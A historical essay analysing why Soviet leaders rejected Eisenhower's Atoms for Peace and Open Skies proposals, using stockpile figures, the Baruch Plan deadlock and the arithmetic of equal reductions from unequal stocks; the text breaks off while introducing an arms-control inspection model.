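# Why a stronger power's offers are dismissed as propaganda: Atoms for Peace, Open Skies and AI

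## The two offers and the nuclear balance behind them

Atoms for Peace and Open Skies were proposals that US President Dwight D. Eisenhower made to the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when both countries had nuclear weapons but the United States had many more. Under Atoms for Peace (December 1953), the nuclear powers would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for civilian use. Under Open Skies (July 1955), the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their military sites from the air. The Soviet leadership treated both proposals as traps, although each would have given the two sides the same duties.

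This seems odd, since one might expect the weaker party to welcome limits on a race it was losing. The same puzzle arose in 2026, when Chinese state media dismissed American proposals to slow frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) as a Cold War tactic. In both cases, the leader is the side ahead in the technology at issue, and the rival is the side that is behind and receives the offer.

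### What Eisenhower proposed

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved" jointly contribute uranium and fissionable material to a new atomic energy agency under the United Nations. Fissionable material means enriched uranium or plutonium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower expected the early contributions to be small and left the ratio between the American and Soviet shares to private talks. He considered it a great virtue of the plan that it could start without a worldwide inspection system.

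Open Skies was a proposal for mutual inspection. At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed to the Soviet delegation that the two countries give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments. Each would then provide the other with facilities for aerial photography and let it take the pictures home to study. The immediate purpose was to guard against surprise attack. Arms reductions would come later, once the two sides had a proven inspection system, and only as far as that system could verify them.

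### How far ahead the United States was

In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower openly told the Assembly that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its earlier start had given it "a great quantitative advantage". He added that the American monopoly was over and that superior numbers could not by themselves prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. Soviet delegates therefore heard the offer in the same speech as a reminder that their arsenal was inferior.

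The American government kept the actual numbers secret for another forty years, until the Department of Energy (1993) released official figures for warheads and their combined explosive yield. The only Soviet figures are outside estimates, such as those in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the disarmament coalition CNDP India. The bomber loads are also estimates, from Norris and Cochran (1997), *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*.

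| | 1953 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 1,169 | 2,422 |
| Soviet warheads (estimate) | 120 | 200 |
| American warheads for each Soviet one | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Combined American yield, in megatons | 73 | 2,880 |
| Bombs carried by American strategic bombers (estimate) | 878 | 1,755 |

Between the two offers, the United States added about 1,250 warheads and the Soviet Union about 80. The total yield of the American stockpile grew even faster than its warhead count, nearly fortyfold, because it now included hydrogen bombs. At least by these measures, the Soviet Union fell further behind in absolute numbers and somewhat further behind in proportion.

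The Soviet figures are estimates, and Kristensen and Norris (2013) note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile. But even if the Soviet Union had twice as many warheads in 1953 as estimated, the American lead would still have been nearly five to one.

The imbalance was probably even greater in bombers than in warheads. Norris and Cochran date the first American B-47 jet bomber fitted for hydrogen bombs to January 1955. By the end of April 1956, more than 1,100 B-47s could carry them. Their list of Soviet intercontinental bombers begins only in 1956, with forty aircraft. The older Soviet Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight. American bombers could also fly from bases in Britain and Morocco, while the Soviet Union had no comparable bases abroad. Its nearest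 airfields to the United States were in Chukotka, across the Bering Strait from Alaska and far from the main American cities.

With a gap of this kind, terms that are equal on paper can have unequal results in two ways. An offer has a freezing effect when such terms preserve or widen the leader's advantage, as equal subtractions from very unequal stockpiles can. It has an exposing effect when they reveal much more about the rival than about the leader, as can happen when the leader already publishes a good deal about its bases and the rival keeps its own secret. The two effects are independent, and a single plan can have both, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 arguably did.

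### The deadlock over what should come first

By 1953 American and Soviet diplomats had been arguing for seven years about the order of steps in nuclear disarmament. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, opened the argument on 14 June 1946. The United States then had about nine bombs, by the Department of Energy's count, and the Soviet Union had none.

Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield them. The emphasis on penalties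 was Baruch's own. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, an earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

The sequence mattered most to Moscow. The Authority would be set up in stages, and one of its first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. As each stage was reached, the United States would share further atomic information and give up national control of its own plants. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch set no date for this, arguing that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

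Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the reverse order. States would first sign a convention outlawing the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and consider how to enforce it afterwards. They would have to destroy all existing stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government chronology hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD, and the Security Council veto would stay. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 news report, records that Gromyko wanted each state to punish violators inside its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had continued the research and held large stocks. He saw little reason to expect better from a bare prohibition of atomic weapons.

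The two sides disagreed about verification, meaning how each would check that the other kept the agreement, and about who would carry the risk until verification worked. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, give up control of its uranium and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and was making more. If the process had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its arsenal and learned a lot about Soviet mines and plants. Even if the plan had been completed, American scientists would still have had the experience of building the bomb, though Baruch promised to give the Authority full information on how to make it. Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its atomic weapons within months and then relied on a control system that did not yet exist and that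 a Soviet veto could block.

The charge of monopoly therefore had substance. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made it in a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October 1946, calling the plan a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly and warning that other countries might find atomic bombs of their own. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand appears to make the same case at more length, saying that the Baruch Plan "postponed everything essential" by making the abolition of the bomb depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions. This is a complaint about the freezing effect described above. The survey of raw materials would have added an exposing effect, since the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits long before the United States gave up a bomb.

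Washington had its own reasons for refusing to go first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that American conventional forces were demobilising fast and that American officials believed Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe. They saw the bomb as making up for the missing divisions. When the Commission voted at the end of December 1946, ten of its twelve members backed a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote helps explain why Moscow insisted on keeping the veto, since it could expect to be outnumbered in any international body that decided by majority. Because Moscow held that veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

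The deadlock lasted into the 1950s and in one respect worsened. To verify a complete ban, inspectors need to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium a country has ever made, because a small error in the accounts can hide several bombs. In 1946 the amount was still manageable. According to a later passage in the chronology at ICAAD, by March 1955, after years of secret production in both countries, the United States was warning that it might be impossible to account for all of it, and that the plans then under consideration could not fully guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower repeated the point at Geneva. This was very likely true, but it changed what the American demand for "controls first" meant for Moscow. In 1946 that sequence had at least ended in the abolition of the bomb, but now it ended in whatever reductions inspectors could verify, which by Washington's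 own account did not include abolition.

Neither of Eisenhower's offers broke this deadlock. With Atoms for Peace, he avoided the dispute by leaving out both general inspection and a ban on nuclear weapons. With Open Skies, he returned to the American demand for inspection first, but again left out the ban, which the Soviet Union had by then demanded for nine years.

### The evidence for Soviet motives

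The Soviet government's demands are easier to establish than its reasons for making them. The evidence comes from public speeches and diplomatic notes, participants' memoirs, and papers from archives that opened after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

Public statements are good evidence of a government's official position but not of the thinking behind it. In autumn 1946, Soviet spokesmen began to speak up for international control, and Stalin told an American journalist that strict control was necessary. The change seems to have been largely an attempt to fix a weak debating position, although the public statements alone suggest movement towards the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces the private discussions, drawing on cables that Sergey Radchenko obtained from Stalin's personal files. In early October, Dmitrii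 Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not mentioning control, and suggested adding a point about inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

Cables like these are the best of the three kinds, since Molotov and Stalin were not writing for an audience. But they leave a lot out, and much of the exchange is about the wording of resolutions, which would matter to a government that wanted a deal as well as to one that wanted to win an argument. Holloway leans towards the second explanation. He points out that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically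 from its monopoly. A reasoned counter-proposal served that purpose whether or not anyone in Moscow expected agreement.

Gromyko's recollection supports the same conclusion. Some forty years later, he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones. Gromyko was well placed to know, as the delegate who rejected the plan, but he was also an old man explaining a decision he had defended in public, and his son published the words in a 2009 book. They deserve some trust mainly because they fit the date of the crash programme. If Gromyko was right, better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, and the complaint about monopoly, however well founded, did not decide the matter.

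None of this necessarily applies to Eisenhower's offers. Stalin died in March 1953, nine months before the UN speech, and his successors faced a different problem because they already had bombs and needed more. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* includes a series of December 1953 telegrams from Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, starting the day before the speech. They were written at the time, but Bohlen could report only what Soviet officials chose to tell an American, along with his guess at what they meant. As evidence of Soviet thinking, the telegrams are therefore closer to a public note than to a cable between Molotov and Stalin.

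## Atoms for Peace: how equal contributions favour the side with more

It is hard to know what Soviet leaders privately thought of the atomic pool, but anyone with rough figures for the American and Soviet stockpiles could work out how the pool would change each stockpile. The effect depends on what each government would hand over and what it could keep.

### How the pool would have worked

Governments would contribute to the pool repeatedly. Some of the material would be normal uranium, as it comes out of the ground, which a bomb-maker must first enrich or convert into plutonium in a reactor. Eisenhower said the Soviet Union had to be one of the contributors. His only limit was that each government would give no more than "elementary prudence" permitted.

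Eisenhower promised the Assembly that scientists could make the agency's store almost immune to surprise seizure. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had suggested diluting the material so heavily that a thief would need a supertanker of liquid to make one bomb. Because every kilogram in the store would come out of the arsenals, Eisenhower could say that the plan would "begin to diminish" the destructive power of the world's stockpiles.

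With no inspection and no ban, each government could have kept the rest of its material, produced more and built as many weapons as it liked. Later that December Bowie (1953), the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in a memorandum, *Atomic Control Plan*, that complete control had to cover production from the mine onwards, storage and use, and guard against secret plants. The pool would have covered only the storage and use of material that governments chose to donate. The Manchester Guardian had already warned that the agency would give the world no new safeguard unless it held a monopoly of fissionable material, according to the CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's Address* (1953).

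Because of these omissions, the plan would have required the Soviet Union to show outsiders little beyond the material it delivered. Any advantage to the United States would therefore have had to come from the quantities of material.

### What American officials expected to gain

Eisenhower seems to have thought of the pool himself. In a letter to a journalist, *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Proposal*, former White House adviser Jackson (1955) traced the idea to a memorandum Eisenhower sent Strauss in August 1953.

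Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant for national security, put the idea to Strauss in a memorandum of 10 September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The two powers would each give the United Nations the same amount of fissionable material for peaceful use. Cutler passed on the suggestion that they might set the amount at a level that the United States could spare from its stocks but the Soviets would find hard to match.

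Strauss replied a week later that the proposal deserved more study but was impractical for the time being, because Washington knew too little about Soviet stocks and production (Strauss, 1953, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*). This was a problem for Cutler's version, because Washington could not choose a quantity that the Soviets would struggle to match without some idea of how much they had.

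Eisenhower (1953) made a stronger version of the argument two days after the speech, in *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*. He wrote that one reason for giving the speech was that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position, in the Cold War and even in an actual war.

The two documents show that American officials had noticed the freezing effect before any Soviet diplomat could complain of it, and that they counted it as a benefit. Neither document proves that the offer was insincere, since a president can want an agreement to succeed and also want his country to gain from it.

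The calculation reflected a specific fear, which NuclearPolicy101 traces to NSC 68, a National Security Council strategy paper from April 1950. NSC 68 assumed that Moscow would attack once it could destroy a hundred leading American cities. American intelligence expected about half of the Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so the danger point was 200 bombs, which NSC 68 expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1954. In January 1953 a State Department panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer reworked the estimate. The panel thought that ruining the American economy beyond recovery might take 600 bombs or might take 15,000, depending largely on how many attackers air defences could stop.

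On this account, Eisenhower hoped that large Soviet contributions to the pool would keep the Soviet stockpile too small for a knockout blow, without the intrusive inspections that Moscow had refused in 1946. He and his staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor".

### The arithmetic of unequal stocks

Eisenhower's claim about giving two or three times as much is correct under a simple condition. Let L be the leader's stock and R the rival's. The rival gives X, which is less than R, and the leader gives k times as much, or kX. The leader's ratio improves if

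(L − kX) / (R − X) > L / R

Multiplying both sides by R and by (R − X), which are both positive, gives

LR − kRX > LR − LX

Taking LR from both sides and dividing by X leaves kR < L, or

k < L / R

The leader becomes relatively stronger whenever the ratio of its contribution to the rival's is smaller than the ratio of their original stocks. The same quantity is a much larger share of a small stock than of a large one, so a leader with ten times the rival's material can give nine times as much and still increase its relative advantage.

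Suppose the leader has 1,000 units, the rival has 100, and the rival gives 40.

| Leader's gift | Leader keeps | Rival keeps | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gifts on either side | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 900 |
| 40 (equal) | 960 | 60 | 16 to 1 | 900 |
| 120 (triple) | 880 | 60 | 14.7 to 1 | 820 |
| 400 (tenfold) | 600 | 60 | 10 to 1 | 540 |
| 480 (twelvefold) | 520 | 60 | 8.7 to 1 | 460 |

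Equal contributions take the leader's advantage from 10 to 1 up to 16 to 1. Giving three times as much as the rival would look generous, but it would still raise the ratio to about 14.7 to 1. The leader would have to give ten times as much to keep the ratio at 10 to 1, and more than that to lower it.

The diary entry is safer than Cutler's memorandum because the condition does not contain X. Eisenhower only needed to know that the American lead was greater than three to one, which was true even if the Soviet Union had twice as many warheads as the later estimates suggest. Cutler's proposal required a good estimate of R, and Strauss told the president that he did not have one.

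Larger contributions change the ratio more. If one side has 1,000 units and the other has 100, giving one unit each moves the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 10.1 to 1, a negligible change. Giving 80 each moves it to 46 to 1. With small early contributions, the freezing effect would have been slight at first, but it could have grown as the contributions continued.

Both countries were also still adding to their stockpiles, the Soviet Union by about 40 warheads a year and the United States by more than 600. Giving up the material in 40 warheads would therefore have cancelled about a year of Soviet growth and a little over three weeks of American growth. This is only a rough guide, because warheads vary in how much material they use and a country may hold material it has not yet built into weapons. But it suggests why an amount that Washington could easily spare might have looked to Moscow like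 a year's delay in catching up.

### How much a better ratio is worth

There are good reasons not to make too much of the 16 to 1 ratio. The absolute gap stays the same if both sides give equal amounts, and it shrinks if the United States gives more. If the leader in the example gives three times as much as the rival, it gives up 80 more units, so an American general could have accurately complained that his side was disarming faster.

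Which measure matters depends on what the weapons are for. The ratio counts if the leader hopes to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Equal gifts of 40 take the leader from ten weapons for each of the rival's (1,000 against 100) to sixteen (960 against 60). If each side wants only to be able to devastate the other's cities in return, it needs enough weapons to do that, and the other side's total is almost irrelevant. Suppose 50 units are enough. Both sides can then destroy each other before and after the gifts, and the leader has gained very little. But if it takes 80 units, the gifts leave the rival unable to retaliate effectively, while the leader still has twelve times what it needs.

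So equal reductions are most dangerous to a weaker side that is near the minimum it needs, and by American reckoning the Soviet Union was near or still below that minimum in 1953. The Oppenheimer panel put the number of weapons needed to knock out the Soviet Union "well into four figures". The American stockpile had only just reached four figures, so tenfold gifts on a large scale would have reduced the force that American war plans required. That is one reason to doubt that Washington would have offered them.

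American planners may have set the threshold too high. NuclearPolicy101 (2025), in later teaching slides, criticises the Eisenhower administration for ignoring how few weapons it would take to knock out the American bomber force's bases or to set off a major nuclear war. Eisenhower partly conceded this in the speech when he warned that an attacker with "the effective minimum number" of bombs could do hideous damage to a well-defended country. If a few dozen bombs were enough to deter the United States, the Soviet Union already had them and could have made a modest contribution to the pool without losing its deterrent.

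Hydrogen bombs weakened the link between material and destructive power still further. A hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissionable material in atomic bombs of the same total yield. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device of 0.4 megatons, about twenty times as powerful as its first bomb. Strauss warned Eisenhower that if the Soviets perfected a true hydrogen bomb, the pool would not delay the danger of a knockout blow by much. The freezing effect was therefore strongest for atomic bombs, which both countries were about to leave behind. In the short run hydrogen bombs probably favoured the United States, which was further along in building them and could get more explosive power out of each kilogram it kept.

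### The Soviet replies

Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, responded at the Assembly's closing session, before Moscow had sent a formal answer. According to the CIA's summary, he said that without an unconditional ban on atomic weapons nobody could guarantee the peaceful use of atomic energy. Radio Moscow's commentators concentrated on the first half of Eisenhower's speech, which described American nuclear strength, and called it a "eulogy of a policy of force". Among Communist newspapers in the West, L'Humanité in Paris saw the proposal as a new version of the 1946 Baruch Plan, and the Daily Worker in New York predicted that Wall Street would get a monopoly of the world's uranium.

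The formal note of 21 December was milder. The Soviet government said it was ready for confidential talks, but it wanted the participants also to consider "solemn and unconditional pledges" never to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass extermination. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1953) treated this as an almost deliberate misreading of Eisenhower's plan, whose merit it saw in avoiding such questions. The magazine acknowledged that Moscow had not strictly made the pledge a condition of taking part, but thought the note came close.

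Washington followed on 19 March 1954 with a memorandum on how the agency would be organised. The Soviet government replied on 27 April with a detailed refusal in an aide-mémoire, an unsigned diplomatic paper setting out a government's position. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) includes what is evidently a rough translation. The aide-mémoire begins with a complaint that the March memorandum had completely ignored the Soviet remarks of December.

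The Soviet Union also argued that if states gave away only a small part of their material, most of the material would still go into bombs. It said production was rising so quickly that the contributions would not reduce the number of new weapons and would only "create the appearance" of a reduction while the arms race continued.

In their most original argument, Soviet officials pointed out that an atomic power station also produces bomb material, because its reactor turns harmless material into explosive material. The proposal did not limit this production, either in individual countries or in the agency itself. The officials concluded that spreading peaceful atomic power would increase the supply of bomb material and so intensify the race that Eisenhower wanted to slow.

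Finally, the Soviet government returned to the plan's lack of a ban on atomic weapons. Even with the pool in operation, it argued, no international agreement would prevent an aggressor from using them at any time and for any purpose. It again asked for a ban under international control. A month later, on 29 May, Pravda made the rejection public and accused the United States of planning an atomic energy cartel.

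### Which objections were sound

The Soviet government's objection about quantity was largely right, at least for the first contributions. Contributions small enough to be harmless to the Soviet Union would not have slowed the arms race. But equal contributions large enough to slow it would have weakened the Soviet Union far more than the United States. Large contributions proportional to each side's stock could in theory have solved this problem, but to agree on them, both governments would have had to disclose their stocks or accept an outside estimate, and the pool's main attraction was that it required neither.

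The demand for a ban was a weaker objection to the pool. Neither joining the pool nor refusing it would have stopped anyone from using a bomb, and Moscow could have joined while still pressing for a ban. The American Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Soviet Propaganda* (1953) noted that Soviet broadcasts rarely discussed how anyone would enforce a ban. By repeating a simple demand to outlaw the bomb, they could attack the West for refusing and avoid the subject of inspection.

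A pledge never to use nuclear weapons would have bound both sides equally, but it too favoured one of them, because the United States relied on those weapons to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The CIA suspected that Moscow wanted to make it politically difficult for the United States to use nuclear weapons in any war except in retaliation. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article on Russian policy, notes that Russia's size allowed it to field larger armies than its rivals, while American diplomats often proposed to freeze a military balance in which the United States led. Each government therefore offered equal terms where they worked to its own advantage.

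The text of Eisenhower's speech does not support the comparison with the Baruch Plan. The new agency would not have owned mines, licensed plants or punished anyone. Daniel Mayer, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly, saw hope in the speech because Eisenhower had dropped parts of the Baruch Plan that Moscow had been refusing for seven years. The Communist newspapers were closer to the truth about the proposal's purpose, if the phrase about the back door is a fair guide to what the White House wanted.

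The reactor objection has held up best. Its physics was slightly overstated, since only breeder reactors make more new fissionable material than they burn. But nearly all reactors turn some ordinary uranium into plutonium, which a country can separate chemically and use in a bomb. American officials knew this. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, a reader's guide to the official AEC history, recounts that around 1952 the Commission considered "dual-purpose" reactors whose private owners would sell electricity to the public and plutonium to the government for weapons. It dropped the idea because its own military reactors already made enough plutonium.

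In 1954 the Americans answered that engineers could develop safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that would reveal any diversion of material to weapons. But according to NuclearPolicy101, Congress heard in 1957 and 1958 that a tenth of nuclear fuel production could easily go unaccounted for even under strict inspection, and that inspectors would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened. Strauss's diluted store protected the material that governments gave to the agency, but nobody had designed an equivalent for the plutonium that would build up in reactors around the world.

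Israel, India and Pakistan did divert American nuclear assistance to military purposes, according to the Arms Control Association. The association also credits Atoms for Peace with the concept of safeguards, the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which eventually grew out of the speech. NuclearPolicy101 gives a longer list of countries that the programme helped, including Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan, but the list mixes states that built weapons with others that only tried to. These cases support the Soviet warning about reactors more than the Soviet conclusion about the arms race, because the harm was mainly in third countries and the two great powers did not need civilian power stations to build their arsenals.

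Moscow also did not act on the warning when it had the chance. During the talks to set up the agency, the American negotiator James Wadsworth proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, which contained plutonium, for safekeeping. Soviet delegates joined India and others in objecting, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. The Soviet government seems to have made a sound argument without caring much about the danger it described.

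The freezing effect was never tested. *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, an article republished by the American campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, notes that the two countries never made joint contributions of fissionable material. According to an American government paper at ICAAD, the Soviet Union did not take up the disarmament part of Eisenhower's proposal but cooperated on peaceful uses. Another paper at ICAAD says the United States later offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. Without a Soviet contribution, such an offer could only narrow the American lead.

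Soviet diplomats put the complaint about unequal stocks most plainly in a later dispute, over an American proposal that both countries stop producing fissionable material for weapons. In documents collected for the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, Eisenhower remarks that such a cutoff would still leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why Washington expected Moscow to agree, when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. A cutoff would not reduce either stock, so a ratio of 10 to 1 would stay the same. If the two sides in the earlier example each kept adding 100 units a year, the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1 within five years, and a cutoff would deny the rival that chance to catch up.

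## Open Skies: how mutual inspection can expose one side

Open Skies would have changed what each government knew about the other, and the Soviet Union had more to lose from that. The plan did not require either country to give up any bombs, so it would have left the American advantage in place. In 1955 the United States had about twelve warheads for each Soviet one.

### What the two countries would have exchanged

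Under the plan Eisenhower presented at Geneva, the two governments would have exchanged maps of their military sites and opened their skies to each other, with no international agency in between. He wanted the exchange to start immediately and did not limit how many pictures each side could take, but he gave no figures for flights or aircraft in his speech.

Analysts could have checked the maps against photographs from the flights. An airfield that appeared in the photographs but not on the maps would have been evidence of cheating. The maps would also have shown analysts where to look first.

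Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) explained the reasoning behind Open Skies to American readers. To win a nuclear war, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons before anyone could launch them, and could hope to do so only by surprise. If each side could watch every bomber, submarine, carrier and missile site that might take part in such an attack, neither could prepare one unnoticed. Each side would have to know at the outset where all these weapons were and be sure that the other was not secretly building more. The article described aerial photographs as essential for detecting secret production.

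In May 1955 the Soviet government had proposed its own plan against surprise attack, in which observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would watch for an army mobilising. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, repeated the proposal at Geneva on the day of Eisenhower's speech. The magazine objected that bombers might strike before the army mobilised, in which case the observers would report the danger too late.

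Aerial photography also reveals more than ground observation does. An observer at a railway junction sees what passes through it, while an aerial camera records everything beneath it, including much that has nothing to do with surprise attack.

### Why equal access meant unequal information

The magazine supported aerial inspection but conceded that Open Skies "would not be an equal bargain". Anyone could photograph 99 percent of American territory by hiring a private plane, and the magazine assumed that Soviet agents had done so long ago. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy, because reconnaissance aircraft could not fly far past the frontier without being shot down and camera balloons drifted with the wind.

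Open Skies would have exposed the Soviet Union much more than the United States. Soviet analysts would mostly have received better pictures of places they already knew about, while American analysts would have seen much of the Soviet interior for the first time.

Even if both sides had learned the same amount, the knowledge would have helped the United States more. Suppose each side's flights let it find nine-tenths of the other's warheads, and it could destroy all the warheads it found. On the 1955 figures, a Soviet attack would leave the United States with about 240 warheads, while an American attack would leave the Soviet Union with about 20. The surviving American warheads would outnumber the whole Soviet arsenal before any attack.

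The assumption also overstates Soviet capability. The Soviet Union had few aircraft that could reach American bases, so a list of targets there would have been of little use to it. Because American aircraft could reach Soviet targets, keeping their locations secret helped defend the Soviet Union, possibly at a lower cost than fighters and radar.

The magazine also suspected a political motive. Photographs of the whole country would have shown the forced-labour camps in detail, and Washington could have published them.

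### The Soviet objections

The Geneva session ended at a quarter to six, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1955). The British and French leaders had praised Eisenhower's speech, and Bulganin, who was chairing, had spoken of favourable solutions. By about six, Eisenhower was at the buffet explaining his idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader and by then the dominant figure in Moscow.

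Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev was polite and said he believed the president was sincere, but he thought Eisenhower's proposed flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. He said the right way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, and that the plan would leave them as they were or even allow them to grow.

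That last remark was a fair reading of the speech, in which Eisenhower had said that Americans would maintain their armed strength and "if necessary increase" it. Bulganin had opened the discussion by proposing ceilings on the great powers' armed forces and a promise by the four governments at Geneva not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower did not respond to either proposal in his speech.

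Eisenhower then appealed to the wartime experience of Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had sided with Khrushchev. He said Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides that no attack was coming. His example supported the Soviet case at least as well as his own, because the wartime photographs would have been valuable for showing Zhukov where to attack.

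Bulganin gave the first public answer on 4 August, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. He argued that photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that either could hide anything it wanted. He also complained that the plan covered only the two countries' territory and ignored their forces elsewhere. On 19 September he wrote to Eisenhower, objecting among other things that the plan was not linked to arms reductions and left out bases in third countries.

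The point about bases was strong because the United States had bomber bases in Britain and Morocco. As first proposed, the plan would have opened every Soviet airfield to photography but exempted some of the American airfields closest to Soviet territory.

It was also easy to fix. On 7 October the United States offered to extend the inspections to other countries and so to its own bases abroad, though the magazine dates the broader offer to late August. On 11 October Eisenhower (1955), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, said he could also accept the Soviet observers at key points. The Soviet government still refused, which suggests that the bases were not its main reason for refusing.

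The proposal's lack of a link to arms reductions was harder to address because, the magazine reports, the Pentagon, the State Department and Eisenhower's disarmament adviser could not agree on what reductions to seek. Britain and France were also uneasy, since their voters wanted actual disarmament and the Soviet charge of "control without disarmament" was close to their governments' own view.

In November Molotov offered to consider aerial photography in the final stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and ban atomic weapons. But both governments had admitted that they had no means of enforcing such a ban, so the final stage was unlikely to arrive. Moscow also wanted to limit American forces to 1.5 million men, which by the magazine's estimate would have made the United States abandon most of its overseas bases or leave only skeleton forces there. The objection about disarmament was sound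 in principle, but it also gave Soviet negotiators a way to demand very large concessions in return for the flights.

In August Bulganin had called the flights ineffective, but during the autumn and winter Soviet spokesmen called them a menace that would identify targets for the American air force. Both claims can be true, because a government can hide bombs in a warehouse but can hardly hide a runway long enough for heavy bombers. Aerial photography can therefore help plan an attack on the bases that would deliver nuclear weapons, even though it is a poor way to verify a ban on the weapons themselves.

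### The objection that no Soviet official could make

Khrushchev's son Sergei considered Soviet weakness the real reason for the refusal, though none of these statements mentions it. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, he recalls that his father feared the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Western negotiators suspected the opposite, that the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous.

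He also remembers a yellow brochure that Eisenhower gave his father at Geneva to advertise the plan. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, showed a whole city, then closed in on houses, cars, and finally a man on a lounge chair reading a newspaper in his yard. Khrushchev admired the technology, and the pictures convinced him that he must never let American planes into Soviet skies.

This is a son's recollection, published decades later, and Bohlen's record contains nothing like it. But Bohlen could not have recorded such an admission, because a leader who told Eisenhower that he was refusing inspection out of weakness would have revealed that weakness. The son's explanation fits the stockpile estimates and would explain why the public objections changed from month to month and continued after the Americans conceded on bases. It is probably at least a large part of the truth.

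### How much inspection an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of problem is a general reason why governments seldom agree to limit arms. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how best to attack it.

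In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Inspection must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the second would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

The first requirement depends on what a cheat can expect to gain and lose. Let:

- τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects secret arming in a given period;
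- λ be the chance that the arming succeeds in that period;
- k be the cost of trying;
- G be how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than after being caught and punished;
- S be the value that the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war.

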